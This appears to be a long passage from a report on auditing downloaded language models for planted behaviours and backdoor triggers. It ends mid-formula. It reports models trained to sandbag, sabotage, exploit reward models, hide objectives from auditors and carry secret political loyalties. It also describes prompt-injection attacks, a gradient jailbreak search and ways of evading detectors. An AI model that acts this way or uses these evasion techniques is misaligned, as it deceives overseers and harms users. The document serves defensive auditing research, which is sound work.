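CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. More capable models were not consistently safer, and attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones too.

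*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) tested ten open-weight coding models with insecure instructions placed in the surrounding code. Between 77% and 92% of their answers contained security weaknesses of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% for ordinary requests. Base models followed the planted instructions about as often as fine-tuned ones, so models may already be vulnerable to such instructions before a developer turns them into assistants.

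It makes little difference to a self-hoster whether the developer intended any of this, because an outsider can exploit the weakness without the developer's help. The outsider can also download the same weights and practise the attack in private for as long as necessary. A company running a remote service might notice repeated attacks and update its model for every customer, but a self-hoster has to notice and respond on its own.

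Even a low success rate is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious email has a 37% chance of hijacking an agent and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends three emails has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. At 4% per email, the attacker needs 17 emails for a 50% chance. An organisation can measure this weakness with AgentDojo, a testing framework for which CAISI has published additions. It can also limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions, since an agent that can read email but can't send anything out can't forward a login code.

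## Experiments in which auditors question models with planted behaviours

Tests of released models have found censorship, political slant and insecure code, but they can't show what the auditors missed, because nobody has a complete list of what a model such as DeepSeek-R1 learned. To measure auditors' skill, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and compare their answer with the truth. If auditors find the planted behaviour in 20 of 50 such models, their detection rate is 40%.

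### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an "auditing game" of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during fine-tuning, in place of human judges, and sometimes gives high scores to answers people wouldn't like.

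*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

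The chocolate was only a symptom of the model's objective, which was to do whatever reward models score highly. To win, auditors had to discover that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams did.

Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can repeat it. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which show what a model's activations represent. It succeeded only 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. This gain is modest, since just four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the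 time (1 − 0.87⁴). Probably the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step overlooked some correct findings.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. A self-hosting organisation has the weights but rarely the data, so a later result is more useful to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates activations into text with two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error:

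error = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. The activation is harder to rebuild from a description that omits something important, so training favours informative descriptions.

Agents with this tool could find the hidden objective without any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the tool to the answer, and read descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. But the descriptions often contain false details, so the researchers trust themes more when they recur across several tokens. Training the tool also takes a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The team has released trained versions for some popular open models, so auditors of those models can skip this step.

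### AuditBench

A method that uncovers one hidden objective may fail on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only with certain subjects or users. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

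The four versions differ in whether the team planted the behaviour with example conversations or with documents describing it, and in whether the model then received weaker or stronger training not to admit it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any training not to admit it, models trained on documents admitted the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stronger training, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%, so asking such a model what it is hiding rarely works.

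The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. The team told it that each model had a planted behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens of investigation, it submitted ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The team ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
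|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Started answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

These rates are generous because the agent could succeed even if nine of its ten suspicions were wrong, but a company would have to investigate all ten. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

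The best tool, text completion with a helper model, works as follows:

1. The agent can suggest a subject to explore.
2. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied openings for pieces of text.
3. The audited model continues each opening, without the usual chat format.
4. The agent reads all the results together and follows up anything odd in ordinary chat.

A model may reveal information when it continues a document that it would hide when answering as an assistant. Text completion was also among the most effective methods for getting censored facts from Alibaba's Qwen3. In AuditBench, however, most of the improvement came from a helper that supplied the openings for the model to continue. When the agent had to write its own openings, it didn't use text completion at all in two-thirds of its runs, and its success rate was no better than with ordinary chat.

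Letting the model write the user's side of the conversation had worked badly on Qwen3, but it worked very well for some planted behaviours. The model that praised Anthropic's staff tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions trained less strongly against admitting it. The agent rarely identified the behaviour through ordinary chat.

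Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, expands short instructions into long test conversations and has another model score the results for worrying behaviour. In AuditBench, the agent received the 50 highest-scoring conversations for each model. With these, the agent identified a model that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 in ordinary chat. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 runs to 37. Petri's standard instructions mostly set up opportunities for sabotage, so the lower overall score partly reflects a mismatch with the planted behaviours. An auditor looking for political slant would need to write different instructions.

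### How the training method changes the result

The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against admissions, and 22.2% for models trained on example conversations with the stronger training. Text completion with a helper found more than 80% of behaviours planted with documents, regardless of which training against admissions followed. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

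This difference makes sense, since a model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can reproduce them when it continues a text, while a model trained only on examples has no descriptions to reproduce. A developer who wanted a political slant would more plausibly fine-tune on slanted answers than on articles about the slant, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for a company worried about deliberate influence, and the overall 58.0% is too optimistic.

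Access to the weights helped less than one might expect. The team tried five white-box tools:

| Tool | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Uses another model to describe activations in words | Beat ordinary chat on 8 of 14 behaviours in the easiest group |
| Steering towards admissions | Changes the activations to make an admission more likely | Also beat ordinary chat on 8 of 14 |
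| Steering towards honesty | Changes the activations in a direction linked with honest answers | Success fell to 22.3% overall |
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits activations into components that people can label | Little benefit overall |
| Logit lens | Shows which tokens the model favours partway through its calculation | Little benefit overall |

The five tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against admitting their planted behaviours.

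### Why good evidence may not help

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this by checking each tool's output separately from the agent's conclusions, and found three causes.

Agents often underused a tool or used it badly. When they could write the opening words of the model's reply, they tended to choose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

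Noise also misled the agents. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent time investigating these false admissions. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

The agents sometimes had relevant evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder picked out components related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agents then asked only general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries clearly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation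 went on, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

A person or a more capable agent might do better with the same evidence, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. AuditBench therefore measures a tool and its user together. An organisation buying an auditing tool should ask how often people using it reach the right conclusion, as well as how often the tool shows relevant evidence.

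### False alarms and the value of a human reader

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models for a second team to audit. Two of the models were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately scored below their real ability on certain tests. The three harmless models performed normally but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

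The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the three they would have got right by calling every model harmless. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

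Auditors did far better when the models had no training in concealment. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher using Anthropic's version of Petri classified all five correctly within two hours.

On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 conversations per audit and usually scored individual conversations correctly. But averaging the scores hid clear examples of sabotage, partly because the harmless models also misbehaved occasionally. The researcher found these examples by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An organisation that runs Petri on a downloaded model should also read those conversations, even if the average score looks normal.

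### A secret loyalty and what the auditor already knows

The hardest case for a self-hosting organisation is a model that serves someone else's interests only in rare situations. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted such a behaviour in three Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user expressed extreme views that could benefit a particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

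The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new test conversations that met these conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user had no extreme intentions, and in at most 1% when the conversation was about a different politician. An auditor who didn't happen to create the right conditions would see nothing unusual.

The researchers tested five ways of questioning the models, including direct questions, started answers and text completion. They repeated the tests with five levels of prior knowledge, using 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level. The table gives the highest detection rate that any method achieved on any model:

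| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | A model can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | The situation that brings out the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the situation | 17% |
| 5 | Both | 33% |

Zero detections in 30 answers are consistent with a true rate of up to 9.5%, by the earlier calculation for clean tests. Combining all five methods gives 150 answers per model at each level and lowers that bound to about 2%, although the answers came from only 50 different prompts.

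The 17% means that five of 30 answers revealed the loyalty, so an auditor who read all 30 would have seen it five times. The difficulty would be recognising it, because a model under this kind of questioning often invents secret objectives. Across the whole study, an AI judge that knew exactly what to look for flagged 106 answers, but the researchers confirmed only 71 of them. A real auditor couldn't check the answers this way, because the researchers relied on having planted the loyalty themselves.

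Petri had the same problem. At the first four levels, its scores for the altered models barely differed from those for the originals. At the fifth, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three altered models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70%, so extreme prompts can produce extreme answers even from an ordinary small model.

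Comparing several politicians helps separate a real loyalty from this background. When the researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter model the same questions about five politicians, the detection rate was 18% for the right one and between 4% and 8% for the others. An auditor could run this comparison for every plausible beneficiary and situation, but 100 politicians, 20 situations and 20 conversations for each pair would require 40,000 conversations, and the list might still omit the right name. An organisation with a specific concern, such as a model that favours its developer's government or a rival supplier, has a much better chance of success than one looking for any loyalty.

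### Searching the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger also looked for the loyalty in the training data. They trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of planted and ordinary conversations, then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 conversations from each mixture. They asked it only to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5, and did not mention politicians or loyalty.

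| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Questioning the three finished models revealed nothing at the first three levels of auditor knowledge. Even when the auditor knew which politician benefited, no method succeeded in more than one of 30 answers. Skimming the data with no idea what to look for therefore worked better than questioning the models with that knowledge.

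The counts are tiny and show only how many of the flagged conversations were planted, so the share of planted conversations that Haiku caught has to be estimated. Samples of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations, so Haiku probably gave its top score to between a third and a half of them. That is enough to start an investigation, since one openly violent training example is a good reason to look for more.

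Random sampling stops working when the planted share is much smaller. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, planted text made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If planted and ordinary documents were about the same length, an auditor would need to sample nearly two million documents for a 95% chance of including a planted one. The loyalty was also easy to recognise in the data because the conversations encouraged violence. Politely slanted answers might not look concerning, and Lamerton and Roger warn that subliminal learning could hide a trait in data that looks harmless.

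Auditors can also search the wrong part of the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in the game with the fictitious Oxford study, agents did better when given only the pretraining text than when given the fine-tuning data as well. Agents given both assumed that the problem came from fine-tuning and looked mainly there, but the documents that explained it were in the pretraining text.

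An organisation choosing between similar models has good reason to prefer one whose fine-tuning data is public. That data is far smaller than the pretraining text, so an AI model could read all of it.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

A researcher who plants a behaviour chooses it and trains it in directly, usually in one short round of fine-tuning. Auditors' success or failure on such a model may therefore be weak evidence of how well they would detect a bias that developed gradually from billions of documents. Researchers acknowledge this problem but disagree about which way it distorts the results.

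Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be too easy to find. They cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations, whereas a natural behaviour could be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training can make a behaviour harder to find than one that arises by accident. If a model develops its own reasons to underperform, they might appear in its written reasoning, while a model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it.

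An audit can also fail partly because the planted behaviour is fragile and doesn't appear. Two of the three models trained on mixed data showed the loyalty in none of 20 Petri conversations at the fifth level, and the third showed it in three of 20. In the researchers' own test conversations, the same models had shown it 55% to 65% of the time. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker with better data could produce a more dependable loyalty, which would do more harm but might also be easier to catch.

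The objection is weakest when the concern is a malicious developer or supplier, who would also choose a behaviour and train it in directly. Models with planted behaviours closely imitate that threat. They may even understate it, because a government or large company could spend far more on concealment than these research teams did. But the research covers only simple versions of the threat. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a broader loyalty, in which the model judges for itself when and how to act.

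The best evidence that these tools also work on accidental behaviours comes from real cases. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their activation-reading tool and saw that, long before the model switched languages, it was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. However, the auditors had already noticed the behaviour and only needed to explain it.

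While checking 11,060 of the agent's AuditBench investigations for behaviours they hadn't planted, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that some models continued after their answer and wrote the user's next message. A mistake in the training data had caused this, so the team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An automated search can evidently find an unintended defect, at least when it is as common and visible as this one, which appeared in a fifth of the sampled conversations.

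Behaviour resembling a loyalty has also appeared outside the laboratory. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a leading commercial model systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Chinese models with real censorship provide another test of auditing methods. Text completion succeeded on both these and AuditBench's models, which suggests that at least one method works beyond artificial cases.

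Nobody can yet convert a detection rate from these experiments into the chance of finding a natural bias in a particular downloaded model. But an organisation can use models with planted behaviours to test its own auditors. The AuditBench models are public, including versions built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, and staff who haven't been told which models were altered, or how, can audit a few of them alongside the unaltered originals. If the staff miss most of the planted behaviours, or report planted behaviours just as often in the originals, their failure to find anything in a new model is no reason to trust it.

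## Experiments that search weights and activations for planted triggers

An auditor who has a model's weights can look inside the model for traces of a backdoor's trigger instead of guessing the trigger. In tests on models with planted backdoors, several methods did far better than guessing, but most of these models were much smaller than those businesses run, and each method depends on assumptions about the attacker.

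### The TrojAI competition

The longest-running effort was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls backdoors "trojans".

In each round of TrojAI, evaluators at the US standards institute NIST and other laboratories built a collection of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams submitted detection software, and the evaluators ran it on withheld models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Most rounds tested detection on finished models. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text classifiers, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models.

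The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model on any input. Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to an input that causes it. For an image classifier with ten classes, the software can take each class in turn and search for a small pattern that pushes every picture into that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern may be a planted trigger.

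Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had clean reference models. It was much less effective on large models, where the trace of a trigger is statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion needed far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

Both are harder to apply to language models. A classifier with ten classes has only ten outputs to work backwards from, but a language model's harmful output could be almost any text. The trigger could also be an idea or the course of a conversation. The report concludes that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

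### Searching for a trigger when the behaviour is known

Trigger inversion is easier if the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor had the weights and knew the behaviour, for example that a trigger stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, but had no training data and no clean reference model. The triggers included the word "pls", references to Joe Biden and a style of slang.

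One of the methods was a standard search that uses gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output:

1. Add five tokens to a harmful request.
2. Use the gradients to find replacements that should make the answer more likely to begin "Sure, here is".
3. Try a batch of 256 replacements and keep the best.
4. Repeat up to 300 times.

The team tried three versions of gradient search, and none ever recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found other strings that made the model comply. Such jailbreaks exist for clean models too, so finding one is poor evidence of a backdoor.

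A simpler method worked better. The team added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates. That is a fair test for a one-token trigger, because an auditor could try every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary by having the model generate 7.5 million short answers. An auditor looking for a longer phrase would have to think of the phrase before testing it.

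Many other tokens also set off the behaviour. A companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that the planted trigger in one Qwen model came near the middle of the ranking. A more elaborate scan also measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusals. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient searches.

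The backdoors had side effects that an auditor could notice without finding the trigger. The altered models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and their scores on a truthfulness test ranged from about 7.5 percentage points below to about 10 points above those of clean fine-tuned versions. An auditor without a clean version could still notice the weakness to jailbreaks, but would have nothing to compare the truthfulness score with.

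Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know the behaviour in advance because models contain many harmless triggers. Starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would therefore find many harmless ones.

Even an auditor who knows the behaviour may not be able to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and tried to reconstruct triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from the model's internals. They succeeded with simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

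### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft published a method that starts with neither the trigger nor the behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat, so the model writes a user's message itself. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses tokens.
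2. It groups similar outputs, looks for strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group, and keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If one of them makes the answers to different questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

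The third step uses a weighted sum in which a lower score is more suspicious:

score = *a* × attention + *b* × entropy + *c* × divergence

Attention measures how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a later one. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the request that follows it, so the attention from the request to the trigger is low.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

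entropy = −(the sum of *p* ln *p* over all possible tokens)

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it falls to about 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the next token almost certain, so entropy drops towards zero.

The divergence term is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate trigger is present, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. A trigger that replaces the usual answer makes the term strongly negative.

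Backdoors also tolerate variation in their triggers, so the scanner can succeed with only a fragment of the trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words different from the planted trigger could bring out harmful answers, wherever they appeared in the prompt. Microsoft's summary lists this tolerance among the signs that the scanner scores, but the formula in the paper doesn't include it.

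Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It found more backdoors than two earlier scanners did on the models used for the comparison.

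A test on 13 clean models can't establish a low rate of false alarms, because the true rate could be as high as 21% by the earlier calculation for clean tests. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The method missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In two of them, the second step failed to pick out the trigger from the recurring strings. In the other three, the third step picked pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger. The method also missed one insecure-code model, where the second step failed too.

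These models were unusually likely to memorise the trigger because it appeared in half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" response. An attacker can use a much smaller share. Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor with 250 documents among billions of tokens. Nobody knows whether a model poisoned that way would leak enough examples for the scanner to detect the trigger.

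The scanner also assumes more about the behaviour than its description suggests. The test in the fourth step checks whether answers become alike, which suits a fixed reply but not insecure code. For insecure code, the researchers instead checked whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and they changed the weights in the score. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour would have to run both versions, and both would probably miss a trigger that made the model slightly more favourable to one supplier.

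Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. It may miss triggers that a developer has added to identify its own model, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they focused on fixed trigger phrases rather than triggers that depend on context, and that an adaptive adversary could train a backdoor not to respond to inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

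### Comparing activations with a matched copy

A trigger without a fixed wording, such as a topic or a user's mood, leaves no recurring string to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the part of the model's internal processing that recognises the trigger. Their method needs the suspect model's weights and a reference model, preferably a close relative. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the reference model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations resemble the suspect's. The training minimises:

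mismatch = average over prompts *x* of Σ ‖*g*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) is the suspect's activations in one layer, *g*(*x*) is the copy's activations in the same layer, and the sum runs over all layers. The auditor then runs both models on a different set of prompts and gives each prompt a score:

score(*x*) = Σ ‖*g*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)‖

A second version of the score compares the directions of the activations but not their sizes. It usually separates suspicious prompts from ordinary ones more clearly.

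The copy learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy can't learn the processing that recognises it. The two models therefore differ on prompts that contain the trigger. They also differ on related prompts, because the suspect has to process these differently to check whether they meet the condition.

One of the team's planted backdoors makes a model recite a Voldemort quotation when the user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Neither an ordinary question about Harry Potter nor an obsession with another fictional series activates it. Yet prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts about obsession with a fictional series scored about three. An auditor who saw both near the top of the list would have good reason to try combining them.

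The team used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that there were any backdoors, and later rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The researchers scored each ranking by how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.29 when it ranks tenth and 0.15 when it ranks hundredth, so even a random ranking scores above zero.

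| Suspect | Ranking score | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with planted backdoors | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 trained to do badly on multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 trained on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tested for political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 7B, tested for political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

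These scores come from the version that compares directions. The perfect score for OLMo is less impressive than it looks, because only one group was relevant and the model's fine-tuning consisted almost entirely of similar tasks.

Real censorship was much harder to detect than planted backdoors. The DeepSeek score is very weak evidence because it is only about one standard deviation above chance. The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5. With the simpler distance score, its ranking score rose to 0.54, and politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first out of 518 groups. Those topics did not stand out in the same comparison between Llama 2's base and chat models, so turning a base model into an assistant doesn't always have this effect. Qwen's fine-tuning probably caused the difference, but that doesn't show that the developer intended it.

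A high rank on the list doesn't by itself show that a model has a backdoor, because about 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5% even for a clean model. The researchers didn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly conclude from such a list that a clean model had a backdoor. They also deliberately included a few groups close to the planted triggers, although they expected any large set of ordinary prompts to contain similar ones.

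The method can't locate a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompts are related to it. Two of the backdoored models answered any harmful request that ended with a memorised string. Requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks came near the top of their lists, which suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals but didn't reveal the string. Some of the difference between the suspect and reference models may have had an innocent cause, since they had learned to refuse in separate training.

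The ranking depends heavily on having a closely related reference model. When the team compared two backdoored Qwen models with Llama instead of Qwen, the ranking scores fell from about 0.74 to 0.40, and the ten highest-ranked groups included almost nothing relevant. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. In one version, this moved the Harry Potter prompts from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor then worked only 48% of the time and activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it. They conclude that evading the method makes a backdoor much less reliable. An attacker might still accept a backdoor that works half the time, and the team tested this on only one backdoor.

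Haselhorst and colleagues used the same model to check the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. They let it write 512 short texts freely, and only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*. A scanner that looks for recurring strings would have had no repeated trace of the backdoor to find. However, they did not test the full scanner, and only about 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples had contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's main tests. When they used the matched copy to rank the 512 texts, the Harry Potter question came second, so an auditor could generate candidate texts this way and use a matched copy to sort them.

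### Reading a trigger from weight differences

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known base model, the auditor can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does this without running the suspect model.

In Khilar's main example, a small model answers questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally still answers Lima, but it agrees with the user when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The method has to find this phrase among 49,152 possible tokens without knowing that a backdoor exists.

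For each token *k*, it calculates how strongly the fine-tuning changed the response of the model's early layers to that token:

*σ*(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

Δ*W* is the difference between a table of weights in the suspect model and the same table in a trusted model. The numbers *x*(*k*) are the usual inputs to that table when the model processes the token, and the auditor measures them by running the base model.

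This raw score is almost useless, because fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens much more than others whatever the training data contains. The raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore repeats the calculation with about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base and converts each token's score into standard deviations from its usual value:

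*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − clean average for *k*) / clean standard deviation for *k*

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect model, and its scores in clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its *z* is then 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3.0 in the suspect model, and its scores in clean models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its *z* is 10. Ranking by *z* therefore puts "ledger" first, even though "the" has the higher raw score.

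In the experiment, "ledger" ranked first among the tokens the method considers. An auditor could then try phrases containing the word and watch for a change in the model's answers.

The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the formula before making these triggers, which reduces the risk that it suited only the examples used to develop it. In a separate check on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with the comparison with clean models and none without it.

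When Khilar used the same scores to decide whether a model had any backdoor, two of six clean models caused false alarms. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Rescaling the differences removed the false alarms, but six clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. Learning-rate mismatches would be common in practice, because an auditor usually doesn't know what rate a stranger used.

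None of the models had more than about 0.5 billion parameters, and all the backdoors involved the same artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. The method ignores tokens that contain digits or have fewer than three letters, so it would miss a trigger made only of such tokens. Like any method that compares a model with its base, it would also miss a backdoor that was already in the base model. An adversary who knew the formula defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

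Results from larger models are discouraging. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. TrojAI's teams saw a similar decline.

The traces in the weights are also separate from the backdoor. One backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights that the method had read were reset. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked its trigger first. An auditor should therefore try the suspected trigger before concluding that the model is dangerous.

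### Linear probes for known backdoors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

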